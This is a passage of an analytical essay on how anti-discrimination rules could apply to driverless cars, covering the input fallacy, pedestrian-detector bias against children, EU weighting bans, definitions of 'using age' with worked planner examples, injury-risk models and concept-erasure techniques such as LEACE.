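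The law checks outcomes through the doctrine of disparate impact, under which a neutral policy can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. The federal government has been withdrawing this doctrine. An executive order of April 2025 told agencies to give such cases low priority. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau moved to remove disparate impact from its rules under the credit act, and in January 2026 the housing department proposed deleting its own disparate-impact regulations. Without the doctrine, federal credit law mainly restricts which features a lender may use, and a lender whose model does not take race as an input faces much less legal risk if its prices still disadvantage a racial group.

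The EU's AI Act also restricts the features a system may use. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether someone will commit a crime. A system may still support a human assessment that is already based on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. Two systems could therefore give the same person the same risk score and only one be lawful, depending on what each based the score on. The word "solely" makes this ban easier to avoid than the one for cars, which forbids "any weighting" by personal characteristics. Article 5 also prohibits some inferences outright, such as deducing someone's race or religion from biometric data, but its list does not include age, sex or disability.

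### The input fallacy

Gillis argues that lawmakers who try to prevent discrimination by removing inputs from an algorithm commit an "input fallacy", because the remaining data carry the same information. To demonstrate this, Gillis trained a model to predict applicants' age from the other variables in a set of Boston mortgage applications. The data recorded age only as above or below the area's median. The model scored 0.84, meaning that, given one applicant from each side of the median, it would rank them correctly 84 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. For marital status, the score was 0.9. The models used mostly traditional lending variables, and Gillis expects richer data to reveal more.

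Removing race and its obvious proxies from a model's inputs does not guarantee similar predictions across racial groups. Gillis simulated a lender that predicted default without using race, then removed the ten variables most closely correlated with race. The gap between the typical predictions for white and non-white borrowers shrank but did not disappear, because a combination of variables can reveal a lot about race even when each one reveals little.

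Removing a characteristic can even widen the gap. In another of Gillis's examples, a lender wants to know borrowers' ability, which predicts repayment, but can observe only whether they went to college. Colleges discriminate against minority applicants, so fewer of them attend than their ability would warrant. A model that excludes race gives college attendance the same weight for every borrower, and so overstates the risk of lending to minorities. Including race corrects this error. Gillis claims only that nobody can tell in advance whether including race will narrow or widen the gap.

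Excluding a characteristic from a model does not guarantee neutral prices, and the groups that benefit may not be the ones most people would guess. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited about 80,000 personal loans from an American online lender whose model excluded race and sex. Loans to men and to Black borrowers earned less profit than loans to other groups, which suggests that the lender had charged them relatively little for their risk. The researchers traced this to miscalibration: the predicted risks did not match actual repayment equally well in every group.

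Some legal scholars still think lawmakers can regulate inputs sensibly. *Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability under the Civil Rights Acts* proposes a statistical test for each input. As Gillis explains, the test splits a variable into a part that predicts the target, such as creditworthiness, and a remainder that does not. If the remainder is correlated with a protected characteristic, a lender may not use the variable. A different remedy is to include the protected characteristic when training a model, then give everyone the same value for it when the model is used. Gillis (2024), in *Orthogonalizing Inputs*, found this unreliable because models trained on strongly correlated data can select different variables and so produce different disparities.

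### Does the argument apply to driving?

Removing a feature from the inputs is harder for a driverless car than for a lender. A bank can delete the column that contains an applicant's age, but a car's camera captures height, posture, gait and clothing in the same image that the car needs in order to avoid the pedestrian. The manufacturer can't remove them without leaving the car unable to see.

An algorithm will use age only if age helps with the task it is learning. Gillis distinguishes characteristics that merely stand in for something else from those that bear directly on the outcome. Better data reduce a model's need for the first kind but make the second easier to infer. Age bears directly on how people move and how badly a collision injures them, so learning it would help a network predict either. Valuing a girl above an old man does not help a network learn to avoid collisions, although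 a network that imitates human drivers could learn that preference if their driving shows it. The input fallacy is therefore most serious for predictions of movement and injury, and less so for the deliberate ranking of lives that the European ban seems mainly aimed at.

Excluding age could also backfire on the road, much as excluding race does in the college example. If a manufacturer managed to make its forecasting network blind to age, the network would predict the same movement for a six-year-old as for an adult in the same position. Since most pedestrians in its training data are adults, it would underestimate how suddenly the child might run, and the car would put children in more danger.

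This argument does not refute the European ban, which forbids a kind of weighting but does not restrict what the car may perceive. A planner can receive an image that reveals a pedestrian's age and still give that person the same weight as anyone else. But the argument does mean that a manufacturer cannot prove compliance easily, for instance by producing a list of inputs without "age" on it.

Gillis proposes that regulators test an algorithm's results instead of its inputs. *Big Data and Discrimination* likewise proposes that they test lenders' pricing rules before use, since an automated rule gives reproducible prices. This suits lending, where a regulator can run thousands of applications through a model in an afternoon. It could work almost as well for ordinary driving. Real crashes will never provide enough forced choices to test, so a regulator would have to simulate them. Comparing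 a car's decisions in simulated scenes that differ only in the pedestrian's age amounts to enforcing a feature rule, because it shows whether age changed the decision.

### Unequal harm without any forbidden use

A car that never uses age in a decision can still be more dangerous to children. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li et al. (2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors, four of them general object detectors, on 8,311 street images from four public datasets. They first labelled the people in the images by age group. On average, the detectors missed 43.89 per cent of children and 23.75 per cent of adults. The gap was statistically significant in 30 of the 32 combinations of detector and dataset.

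Detectors probably do worse on children because children are smaller and take up fewer pixels, and detectors of every kind are worse at detecting small objects. A rule that forbids the use of certain features would have nothing to forbid in this case.

The results for sex and skin tone are less clear. Overall, the detectors missed women slightly more often than men, by 1.19 percentage points, but the difference was not statistically significant. At night the gap grew to 3.37 points and was significant. The detectors also missed light-skinned people slightly more often than dark-skinned people, by an average of 0.44 points, but this difference was not significant.

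King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023) announced an earlier version of the same study, and Biometric Update's *Autonomous cars may have a person detection bias problem with complexions* reported that detection was 7.52 per cent better for light-skinned people. The current version no longer contains that finding, but *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) cites work on two older detectors that were more accurate for light-skinned people. The evidence on skin tone is therefore mixed, while the finding on children has appeared repeatedly.

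These miss rates do not apply directly to cars now in service. The detectors worked from single camera images, whereas a robotaxi such as Waymo's has other sensors and captures many images of the same person. The sample also had only 591 children, compared with 19,524 adults. The difficulty of detecting small bodies does carry over to real cars.

An outcome rule that limits only the gap in miss rates between groups could favour a worse detector. Of the eight detectors, CSP had the smallest gap between children and adults, at 12.68 percentage points, but it missed half of all children. Faster R-CNN had a larger gap, 20.82 points, but missed only 26 per cent of children and 5 per cent of adults. Such a rule would favour CSP, even though it missed more of both groups. An outcome rule for detection therefore needs a maximum miss rate for each group as well as a limit on the difference.

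Such a rule would also have to set how confident a detector must be before a detection counts. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, tested eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in 31 European cities. When they raised the required confidence from zero to 0.75, the miss rate of one detector, ALFNet, rose from 7 to 61 per cent. A manufacturer free to choose the threshold could therefore report a much lower miss rate by setting it low, although this would also produce more false alarms.

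Khoshkdahan and colleagues studied posture instead of age or sex. The detectors did worse on people with their legs together, with straight arms, or seen from the side, and hiding the legs hurt detection more than hiding the head. The side view matters most for safety, because it is how a person crossing the road usually appears to an approaching car. A maximum miss rate for crossing pedestrians would cover this weakness, but a rule that compared only legally protected groups would not, because viewing angle is not a protected characteristic in equality law.

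Newer research also finds differences in how software treats people it has detected. In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave language models written descriptions of 3,157 street scenes in which a pedestrian meant to cross, and asked whether the car should stop. Qwen-3, a small model, stopped for 92 per cent of pedestrians when the description gave no sex, but for 61 per cent of those described as female. It stopped for only 10 per cent of those described as paralysed. Mistral stopped slightly more often for women than for men. Any differences in the results for GPT-4o, a much larger model, were about half a percentage point.

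These were general-purpose models reading text, and no company is known to use them this way to drive cars. But nobody had programmed the preferences, and human drivers have similar ones. Yoldas and colleagues cite American research in which Black pedestrians waited 32 per cent longer than white pedestrians for drivers to let them cross. Cars yield to pedestrians far more often than they face fatal dilemmas, so a regulator could measure a bias in yielding within weeks.

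### Choosing between the rules

A legislature that wants to protect both the old man and the girl needs both kinds of rule. In the rare cases where a car must choose whom to hit, only a feature rule addresses the wrong of choosing by characteristics such as age. For detection and yielding, an outcome rule is better, because an inspector can measure the results without having to explain how the network produced them. The feature rule should still let cars use signs of age to drive more cautiously.

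The table assumes that the feature rule covers both emergencies and ordinary driving, which the present European ban does not.

| Harm | Feature rule | Outcome rule |
|---|---|---|
| The planner favours the young when it must endanger someone | Catches it, if an inspector can detect the preference | Misses it, because real cases are too few |
| The car leaves young people slightly more room on ordinary streets | Catches it, if an inspector can trace the difference to age | Catches it, given enough measured passes |
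| The car yields less often to disabled pedestrians | Catches it if disability or a proxy affects the decision | Catches it quickly, because yielding is common |
| The planner uses height or mass as a stand-in for age | Catches it only if the rule covers proxies | Catches it only if the effect is large enough to measure |
| The detector misses children because they are small | Misses it, because no decision uses age | Catches it through miss rates by age group |
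| The detector misses everyone equally often | Misses it | Catches it only with a maximum miss rate; a limit on gaps is not enough |
| The car underestimates how suddenly children move because its maker removed age | Misses it, and may cause it if the rule is too broad | Catches it through collisions and near misses involving children |

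## Defining which uses of age, sex or race are forbidden

A legislature that adopts a feature rule has to say what counts as using a characteristic. "Do not use age" has at least four possible meanings, which rule out different car designs. The loosest would allow a car to work out people's ages from its camera images and steer towards old people, while the strictest would forbid it from registering that a figure at the kerb is the size of a child.

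### Four definitions

Let a be a pedestrian's age, x everything else about the scene, r the network's representation of the scene and D the manoeuvre the planner picks. As before, the planner multiplies the collision probability p, the expected injury h and the weight w.

- Input definition: age is not an input. The planner computes D = f(x), with no field for age.
- Representation definition: nobody can read age from the representation. In symbols, P(a | r) = P(a), so knowing r does not improve a guess at the person's age.
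- Decision definition: changing age alone never changes the decision. D(x, a) = D(x, a′) for every scene x and any two ages a and a′.
- Weight definition: age does not enter the weight. w(x, a) = w(x, a′), but p and h may still vary with age.

The same definitions work for sex, race or disability if a stands for that characteristic instead.

The input definition is the easiest to check but achieves the least, because almost every car already meets it, regardless of what the car's network infers from the camera image.

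The representation definition is the strictest. If the planner receives only r, and r carries no information about age, the car's decisions across all its traffic will be unrelated to age. But height and posture also reveal age, so the network would have to discard them, and the car could no longer take extra care near children. The definition also rules out harmless cars, because a network may encode age as a by-product even if the car never uses it. Whether engineers can remove such information from a network is a separate problem.

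Under the decision definition, the network may encode age as long as changing a pedestrian's age alone would not change what the car does. A change in age alone is hard to define because people's bodies change as they get older. A rule therefore has to specify which visible signs of age change along with age.

The weight definition covers only the value the planner assigns to harm. Under it, a car may predict that a child will run or that an old man will break a hip, as long as it gives equal harms equal weight regardless of who suffers them.

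### Two pedestrians and three planners

Suppose a car can no longer stop. If it swerves left, it has a 0.10 chance of hitting a 75-year-old, who would have a 0.30 chance of dying if hit. If it swerves right, it has a 0.12 chance of hitting a 25-year-old, who would have a 0.10 chance of dying if hit. These numbers are invented.

One planner uses age in its injury model and gives the 75-year-old and the 25-year-old a weight of 1 each. A second uses the same death risk, 0.15, for everyone, which would be the correct average if a quarter of the people hit were like the 75-year-old and the rest like the 25-year-old. A third uses the age-based risks but weights each death by the years the person has left, 10 for the 75-year-old and 55 for the 25-year-old.

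| Planner | Cost of going left | Cost of going right | Choice | Expected deaths from that choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age-aware injury model, equal weights | 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.030 | 0.12 × 0.10 = 0.012 | Right | 0.012 |
| Pooled injury model, equal weights | 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.015 | 0.12 × 0.15 = 0.018 | Left | 0.030 |
| Age-aware injury model, weighted by remaining years | 0.030 × 10 = 0.30 | 0.012 × 55 = 0.66 | Left | 0.030 |

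The pooled planner does not use age, which adds 0.018 expected deaths per emergency. In a thousand such emergencies, thirty 75-year-olds would die instead of twelve 25-year-olds. A ban on using age would therefore harm the older person, whom most people would expect it to protect.

Ignoring age does not always lead to a worse choice. With these death risks, the pooled and age-aware planners choose differently only when the collision probability on the left is between one third of the probability on the right and the full probability on the right, which here means between 0.04 and 0.12.

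The age-aware planner with equal weights satisfies the weight definition but not the decision definition, because it would go left if the person on the left were 25. The pooled planner satisfies both, provided age does not affect its collision forecasts either, but it could still fail the representation definition if its perception network encodes age. The planner that counts remaining years fails both the weight and decision definitions, but it would meet the input definition if it estimated ages from the camera image.

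Both planners go left, so an observer could not tell the one that ignores age from the one that ranks people by it. Changing one person's age would not reveal the ranking either. The planner that ranks by age would still go left if the person on the left were 25 (0.55 against 0.66) or if both people were 75 (0.30 against 0.36). It goes right only when the two people change places (0.55 against 0.36). The decision definition therefore has to hold for every scene and every combination of ages.

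The pooled planner is also less neutral than it looks. It uses a death risk of 0.15 for both people, which is half the older person's real risk and one and a half times the younger person's. It therefore makes the same choices as an age-aware planner that gives the older person a weight of 0.5 and the younger a weight of 1.5. The 25-year-old's weight is three times as high, although nobody intended this.

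### How much age matters in a collision

The invented death risks are close to published ones. Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, analysed 202 crashes in which the front of a vehicle hit a pedestrian aged 16 or over. Because their sample contained too many severe crashes, they reweighted it to match national figures. They then fitted an S-shaped curve for the risk of death:

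risk = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ), where s = −3.280 + 0.123(v − 42.79) + 0.047(b − 85.25) + 0.319(m − 0.59) + 0.030(a − 42.42)

Here v is the impact speed in km/h, b is the height of the bonnet's front edge in centimetres, m is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman, and a is age in years. For an ordinary car with a front edge at 75 cm, and with sex set to the sample average, the formula gives a risk of death at 60 km/h of 10 per cent for a 25-year-old and 34 per cent for a 75-year-old. At 50 km/h the risks are 3 and 13 per cent, and at 30 km/h they are 0.3 and 1.3 per cent.

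Leaving age out of the injury model therefore adds deaths mainly in fast collisions. With the collision probabilities from the example, an age-blind planner would cause about 22 extra deaths per thousand emergencies at 60 km/h, but only about one at 30 km/h. Braking hard before impact removes most of the difference.

An older American study, Tefft's *Impact Speed and a Pedestrian's Risk of Severe Injury or Death* (2011), found a larger effect of age. It used records of 422 pedestrians from the 1990s and estimated that a 70-year-old has the same risk of death as a 30-year-old hit 10.4 mph (17 km/h) faster. In Monfort and Mueller's formula, the same age difference is equivalent to about 10 km/h. Both estimates are imprecise. Tefft's 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 5.4 to 15.4 mph, and in Monfort and Mueller's study the effect of age on deaths narrowly missed statistical significance,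 although its effect on serious injury was significant.

Age is a standard input to injury models in Europe as well. In *Safe speeds*, Lübbe, Wu and Jeppsson (2022) modelled German crash injuries as a function of closing speed and age for pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and car drivers. An engineer who used the best available injury model would therefore include age in the planner unless somebody decided to remove it.

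The evidence for an effect of sex is much weaker. Monfort and Mueller estimated that a man's odds of dying were 1.38 times a woman's, but the confidence interval ran from 0.30 to 6.42, so their data do not show which sex is at greater risk. Neither American study used race as an input. On this evidence, a rule that kept sex and race out of the injury model would not measurably increase deaths.

Children are missing from both American curves. Tefft left out everyone under 15 because only five of the 126 children in the data had died. *Injury and fatality risks for child pedestrians and cyclists on public roads* covers children and puts the risk of death for those under ten hit by buses and trucks at 1.78 times that of adults in their twenties hit by cars. That comparison mixes the effect of age with the effect of the vehicle. A manufacturer would have little to base an age-aware injury model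 for children on.

### Whether the EU ban covers the injury model

The EU regulation bans weighting by personal characteristics but recommends taking vulnerability into account. It does not specify whether a planner that predicts worse injuries for a 75-year-old than for a younger pedestrian is weighting by age or accounting for vulnerability.

On a narrow reading, the ban covers only w. An estimate that a 75-year-old is more likely to die can be correct or incorrect regardless of how much anyone values that person's life. The European Commission also requires the system to minimise risks to the safety of occupants and other road users, and a planner cannot do this well with injury estimates that it could easily improve. If vulnerability includes frailty, the regulation recommends a model that takes age into account. The German ethics commission had rejected any "distinction" by personal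 features, and lawmakers then chose the narrower word "weighting", which also supports this reading.

On a broad reading, the ban also covers h, because it applies to "any" weighting and a factor derived from age changes the planner's total by the same amount in h as in w. The 25-year-old in the example also has a reasonable complaint, because the car steers towards people like her precisely when they are young enough to be likely to survive. The recommendation about vulnerability, which may not cover frailty, cannot override the ban.

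A supporter of the narrow reading can reply that the pooled model also amounts to a weighting, of 0.5 and 1.5. But the ban concerns the basis of the weighting, and a model that never receives people's ages does not weight them by age, even if the result favours one group.

The narrow reading seems slightly better, because the regulation mentions only valuing a harm, which is a separate step from estimating it. A manufacturer's lawyers will probably still recommend the pooled model, which complies with the ban on either reading and at worst disregards a recommendation. Geisslinger and colleagues also left age out of their injury model. The official commentary by Ciuffo and colleagues does not address this question, so manufacturers have a legal reason to choose the design that, in the example, kills more people. The Commission could settle the question with one sentence stating whether injury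 estimates may depend on age.

### Duties of care towards children and older people

A total ban on using age would conflict with ordinary traffic law. Section 3(2a) of Germany's road traffic regulations (StVO) requires drivers to behave so as to rule out any danger to children, older people and people in need of help, in particular by slowing down and being ready to brake. When lawmakers added the provision, they cited the worrying number of accidents involving these groups and made clear that slowing down alone may not be enough.

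The EU regulation requires a driverless car to obey the traffic rules of the country it is driving in. A car approved under it and operating in Germany therefore has to treat a seven-year-old and a seventy-year-old differently from a thirty-year-old, which it can do only if something in its software responds to signs of age. If the regulation's restriction on using age followed the representation definition, a manufacturer could comply with it only by breaching the requirement to obey traffic rules. The decision definition would create the same conflict if it applied to all driving.

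The duty is well founded because age helps predict how people move. *Examining Injury Severity of Pedestrians in Vehicle–Pedestrian Crashes at Mid-Blocks* found that, in collisions away from junctions, pedestrians over 65 were 27.1 per cent less likely to have darted or run into the road. *Qualitative Field Observation of Pedestrian Injury Hotspots* cites research in which older people tended to overestimate their own walking speed and misjudge when an approaching car would arrive, although other studies found them more cautious and more likely to obey crossing signals. A forecast that ignored age would therefore be wrong about some older people as well as about children.

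Extra caution also differs from choosing between people because it usually delays someone by only a few seconds. A car that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 21 metres to stop from 50 km/h, and about 9 metres from 30 km/h. If it slows down because a child is standing at the kerb, everybody else on that pavement is safer as well.

This changes when the car makes room for one person by putting another at greater risk. A car that moves away from a child and towards a cyclist transfers risk from the child to the cyclist. If it would not have done so for an adult, it transferred the risk because of age. A rule can allow the car to slow down and still forbid it to transfer risk in this way.

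Another solution is to give everyone the margin a child needs. The European Commission's 2026 rules for automated valet parking do this by requiring the car to keep a safe distance based on the "smallest relevant object", defined as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. The software never has to determine whether a person is a child. However, the manufacturer specifies how small that road user is, and the approach suits car parks, where the rules cap the speed at 30 km/h. On a busy shopping street, a car would hardly move if it had to allow for every adult on the pavement running out as a six-year-old might.

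### Height, gait, wheelchairs and prams

A car can judge a person's age mostly from proxies, such as height. A rule that permits all proxies would let a manufacturer replace "age 8" with "height 125 cm", but banning every proxy would take away most of the information the car needs about pedestrians.

The decision definition has one version that allows proxies for age and one that forbids them. Let z stand for the visible attributes that tend to go with age, such as height, gait and clothing. If proxies are allowed, the rule is D(x, z, a) = D(x, z, a′), where age changes and z stays the same. If they are forbidden, the rule is D(x, z(a), a) = D(x, z(a′), a′), where z changes with age. The first rule requires the car to make the same decision for a short adult and a tall child who are the same height, in the same place and moving in the same way. The second also requires it to make the same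 decision for an average adult and an average child.

Height is hard to classify because it directly affects injuries. Monfort and Mueller explain that a bonnet edge above a pedestrian's centre of gravity strikes the torso and tends to throw the person forward, where the vehicle may run them over. A lower edge is more likely to roll the person onto the bonnet. The median pickup in their sample had a front edge at 109 cm, against 75 cm for the median car. The same vehicle can be much more dangerous to a short person than to a tall one, so they excluded under-16s. Tefft's model includes height, weight and body mass index. Using height in an injury model reflects a real mechanism, but it also means treating children differently from adults and, on average, women differently from men.

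Whether a planner's use of gait should be forbidden depends largely on what the planner does with it. Somebody who walks at half the usual speed is in the road for twice as long, whether the reason is age, a sprained ankle or a heavy suitcase. A planner that uses the measured speed treats all three people the same. If it infers from a shuffling step that a person is frail, and then raises its estimate of how badly a collision would injure them, it is using gait as a proxy for age or disability.

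A driverless car must not ignore a wheelchair, even though the wheelchair reveals a disability almost directly. The EU regulation lists wheelchair users among the road users that the system must detect and respond to appropriately. Wheelchair users sit lower, so a parked car can hide them, and they cannot jump aside. These differences justify looking carefully and leaving more time, but not counting harm to a wheelchair user as more or less serious than the same harm to somebody on foot.

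A pram matters mainly because there may be a second person in it. If the planner estimates a 0.8 probability that a pram is occupied, it can add a second person's risk, multiplied by 0.8, to its sum. This counts people, which the EU ban allows. Giving more weight to the adult pushing the pram, on the theory that parents matter more, would not be counting people, and it would also favour women if they push prams more often than men.

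Legislators can avoid some of this by naming visible signs in the law. Under section 3 of Austria's road traffic act, reproduced on the legal website JUSLINE, road users may normally trust one another to obey the rules. The exceptions include children, people with impaired sight who carry a white cane or wear a yellow armband, people with an obvious physical impairment, and anyone whose conspicuous behaviour shows that they cannot recognise or respond to the dangers of traffic. Drivers must slow down for all of them and be ready to brake. Unlike the German provision, Austria's does not mention old age, so an old person who walks briskly and attentively gets no special treatment. An engineer can test for a white cane more easily than for being "older", and the rule treats people according to what they may need on the road.

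### Wording for a narrow and a broad rule

A narrow rule would adopt the weight definition:

> When comparing manoeuvres, the driving system must not count the same risk of the same injury as more or less serious because of a person's age, sex, race or disability, or a proxy for any of these.

A manufacturer would have to show that its planner gives people equal weights, including any weights learned in training. It would also have to show that its injury model estimates risk accurately, since a firm could otherwise hide a preference in those estimates. In the two-pedestrian example, a firm that wanted to spare the young could enter a death risk of 0.11 for the 75-year-old instead of 0.30. The car would then go left (0.011 against 0.012) with every weight still set to 1. The safeguard is to check that the model is calibrated, meaning that among 75-year-olds given a 30 per cent risk of death,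 about 30 per cent do die.

The available data can confirm this only roughly. At one end of the confidence interval for the age effect in Monfort and Mueller's formula, with everything else held fixed, the risk at 60 km/h is 16 per cent for both people. At the other end, it is 6 per cent for the 25-year-old and 64 per cent for the 75-year-old. A firm could cite the same study for almost any figure in between.

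End-to-end networks present a more basic problem because they contain no quantity called w. To comply with a narrow rule, the manufacturer of such a system would have to show that the car treats old and young people no more differently than their different movements and injuries justify. This requires building a separate injury model for comparison.

A broad rule would adopt the decision definition, with an exception for caution:

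> When a choice of manoeuvre shifts risk from one person to another, the driving system's choice must not change with those people's age, sex, race or disability, or with how these affect their appearance, if their number, positions and observed movements stay the same. The system may still respond to signs of age or disability by slowing down, keeping more distance or anticipating movement, if this does not materially raise the risk to anyone else.

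This wording forbids both age-aware planners in the example and allows the pooled one. It also prevents the planner from using height to estimate injuries when choosing between people, because height is part of how old someone looks. It leaves the duty of care in the StVO intact. However, a regulator would have to set a numerical threshold for "materially", since even gentle braking slightly raises the risk of a collision from behind.

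The manufacturer would have to show that, across a wide range of scenes, the car makes the same choice when the people change but their movements do not. If the car behaves differently, the manufacturer would have to show that the difference only adds caution. The manufacturer would not need to identify a weight or defend an injury model, so the obligation would be the same for a modular planner and an end-to-end network.

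For sex and race, the broad rule is clearly better because it does not appear to cause any more deaths. It should apply to the car's decisions, but manufacturers should still be free to label test images by sex and skin tone, because they could not otherwise check whether the car detects everyone equally well. Age is more difficult. The narrow rule would save more lives if its injury estimates were accurate, but an inspector would have to trust a model based on a few hundred crashes, and the newest cars may have no weight to inspect. Under the broad rule, more people, mostly older, would die in rare, fast emergencies, but an outsider could test whether a car complies. The broad rule is probably still better for age as long as most new systems are large trained networks, though older people should have a say in whether to accept it.

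## Building a car that does not use the forbidden characteristic

Engineers can keep a pedestrian's age from the planner, let the planner use it only for some purposes, or try to remove it from a network that has already learned it. The methods with the strongest guarantees require a driving system with separate stages, which fewer and fewer new cars have.

### A planner that receives only a few quantities

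The simplest design restricts what reaches the planner. The perception system detects road users and passes on four facts about each one: position, speed, size and class, such as pedestrian, cyclist or lorry. The planner does not receive the camera image. If two people have the same four values, the planner has to treat them alike, whatever their age, sex or race. An inspector can confirm this by reading the specification of the data passed between the two components, without understanding the network that produces them.

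The research planner of Geisslinger and colleagues comes close to this design, although it also receives a predicted path for each road user. Its cost for the risk in a manoeuvre has four parts:

risk cost = k₁B + k₂E + k₃M − k₁R

B is the average risk across all road users, and E is the average difference in risk between pairs of them. M reflects the worst injury anyone could suffer, however unlikely, and R is the discount for people responsible for the danger. The constants k set the weight of each part. The researchers weighted the parts equally in their simulations and left the final values to public debate.

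In simulations, the researchers compared their planner with the selfish planner and a standard planner that ignored risk. Taking risk into account lowered it for every group of road users. Compared with the selfish planner, the researchers' planner lowered the risk to pedestrians and cyclists by more than it raised the risk to the car. The researchers left the responsibility discount out of this comparison because the simulated road users could not react to the car. The results suggest that a planner can distribute risk reasonably well without knowing anyone's age. They don't show how many injuries knowing ages would prevent, because none of the three planners had that information.

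A planner like this can still disadvantage children. Suppose the responsibility discount halves the weight of a pedestrian who breaks a traffic rule. Suppose also that children break a rule in 20 per cent of dangerous encounters and adults do so in 5 per cent. The average weight is then 0.9 for children and 0.975 for adults, although the planner has no information about who is a child. A manufacturer could avoid this by exempting pedestrians from the discount.

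A pedestrian's size can also reveal age. In a hand-written planner, an inspector can check that height and width serve only to calculate whether two bodies will touch. If the planner is a trained network, it can use height as a stand-in for age in any way that fits its training data. Giving every pedestrian the same standard outline and mass prevents this. The outline has to fit the largest adult, so the car will sometimes wait at a gap it could have used.

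The main drawback of withholding pedestrians' ages from the planner is that it cannot take the extra care near children that German traffic law requires. Engineers can restore some of that care by having the perception system lower the maximum speed for a stretch of road when it detects a child nearby. The planner receives only the new limit, so the car slows down for everybody there, and the planner cannot identify the person who triggered the change.

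### Age for predicting movement but not for weighing harm

A lower speed limit does not help the car anticipate where a child will run. A second design therefore uses age in the movement forecast but not in the injury model or the weights. This design satisfies the narrow rule on equal weighting, and an inspector can again check the connections between components. However, age still affects the planner's choices through the collision probability.

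The effect can go in either direction. Suppose the software predicts where an adult and a child will be in one second, and its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres for the adult and 0.6 metres for the child. If the side of the car will pass 0.9 metres from each person's expected position, the adult has a 0.1 per cent chance of moving into its path and the child has a 6.7 per cent chance, so the planner sensibly gives the child more room.

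Suppose the car must head straight for one of them. It is 1.8 metres wide, so it will hit anyone who is still within 0.9 metres of its centre line. The chance of being hit is 99.7 per cent for the adult and 86.6 per cent for the child. With equal weights and identical injury estimates, the planner steers at the child, because the child is more likely to have moved away. These figures are invented, and in the last half second before an impact both margins would be much smaller. But the example shows that a forecast meant to protect children can make the car steer at them in an emergency.

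The broad rule forbids this choice because it would change with a person's age even if everyone's observed movements stayed the same. To comply, a manufacturer could run two forecasts. The first would use age, but the car could act on it only by slowing down or keeping more distance, and only if this did not materially endanger anyone else. The second would use only observed movement, and the planner would rely on it whenever the car had to shift risk from one person to another. This takes more computing power, and the second forecast will be less accurate.

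A trained planner could also work backwards from the forecast. If wide margins of error usually belong to children, the margin itself reveals age, and the planner could use it for any purpose. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, provide a way to measure this. They separate what a permitted output reveals about a person from what the rest of the data adds. When the output is a simple yes or no, the most it can reveal is

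AUC = ½ + |β| / 2

where β is the difference between the two groups in how often the answer is yes. AUC is the chance of picking out the right person from a random pair with one member of each group. If the forecast marks 60 per cent of children and 10 per cent of adults as likely to run, β is 0.5 and the AUC is 0.75. An inspector who can identify children more reliably than that from everything the planner receives has found an additional leak.

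A lower attacker score does not rule out a leak. He et al. tested this on chest X-rays, with a collapsed lung as the permitted diagnosis and a chest tube as the private fact. Predicting the tube from the diagnosis alone gives an AUC of about 0.89. After they applied an erasure method, an attacker who saw only the processed image data scored below that. But among patients with the same diagnosis, the data still revealed who had a tube.

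### Removing age from a representation

Both designs depend on engineers deciding what passes between components. In a jointly trained system, engineers would have to remove age from the learned representation.

One way to remove it is adversarial training, which sets two networks against each other. An encoder turns the camera image into a representation, and an adversary tries to guess age from that representation. The adversary learns to reduce its own error, while the encoder learns to minimise

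driving error − λ × adversary's error

λ sets how much driving performance the engineers will give up to hide the characteristic. If training succeeds, the adversary can only guess the characteristic, but a different adversary might still detect it. Elazar and Goldberg, in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018), used the method to hide writers' race, sex and age from text classifiers. They then trained a new classifier on the finished representation, and it recovered information that the first training seemed to have removed. Training against five adversaries at once reduced the leak. According to *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), adversarial erasure is still often incomplete and its training can be unstable.

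Linear concept erasure offers a mathematical guarantee, though a limited one. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues introduced the best-known method in *LEACE* (2023). Let a be 1 for a child and 0 for an adult, and let rⱼ be any number in the representation. Their condition is

Cov(rⱼ, a) = 0 for every j

Zero covariance here means that children and adults have the same average for every number in the representation. LEACE does this while changing the representation as little as possible. It rescales the data so that it varies equally in all directions, removes the direction that varies with age, and reverses the rescaling.

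Take four pedestrians and a representation of only two numbers.

| Pedestrian | Before erasure | After erasure |
|---|---|---|
| First child | (5, 2) | (4, 2) |
| Second child | (5, −2) | (4, −2) |
| First adult | (3, 1) | (4, 1) |
| Second adult | (3, −1) | (4, −1) |

Before erasure, the first number averages 5 for children and 3 for adults, and its covariance with a is 0.5. The second number averages 0 in both groups, so its covariance with a is 0. LEACE therefore replaces the first number with the overall average, 4, and leaves the second alone. After erasure, a linear classifier, which adds up weighted inputs, can do no better under standard training than give every pedestrian the same 50 per cent probability of being a child.

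The second number still distinguishes the children from the adults, because its square is 4 for both children and 1 for both adults. The number might encode sideways speed, which could average zero in both groups but vary more among children. A neural network can learn to compute something like a square, so a planner that contains a neural network could still separate the groups perfectly.

Erasure also conflicts with forecasting. He and colleagues prove that if an attribute is statistically associated with the task, erasing it across the whole population either removes the representation's linear signal for the task or leaves the attribute linearly readable among people with the same task label. Since children run into the road more often than adults, a network cannot hide age completely and still predict running well. They propose erasing the attribute separately within each task group,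 such as people who are likely to run and people who are not. On X-rays, this recovered most of the accuracy lost with LEACE. The method would suit a car that may use age only for forecasting, but its guarantee is also limited to linear classifiers.

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) presents a method for erasing nonlinear traces of a characteristic. It works in steps, so engineers can see how much usefulness they lose at each one. The loss was smaller with representations from more capable models, so it may shrink as networks improve.

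### What medical researchers learned about blinding

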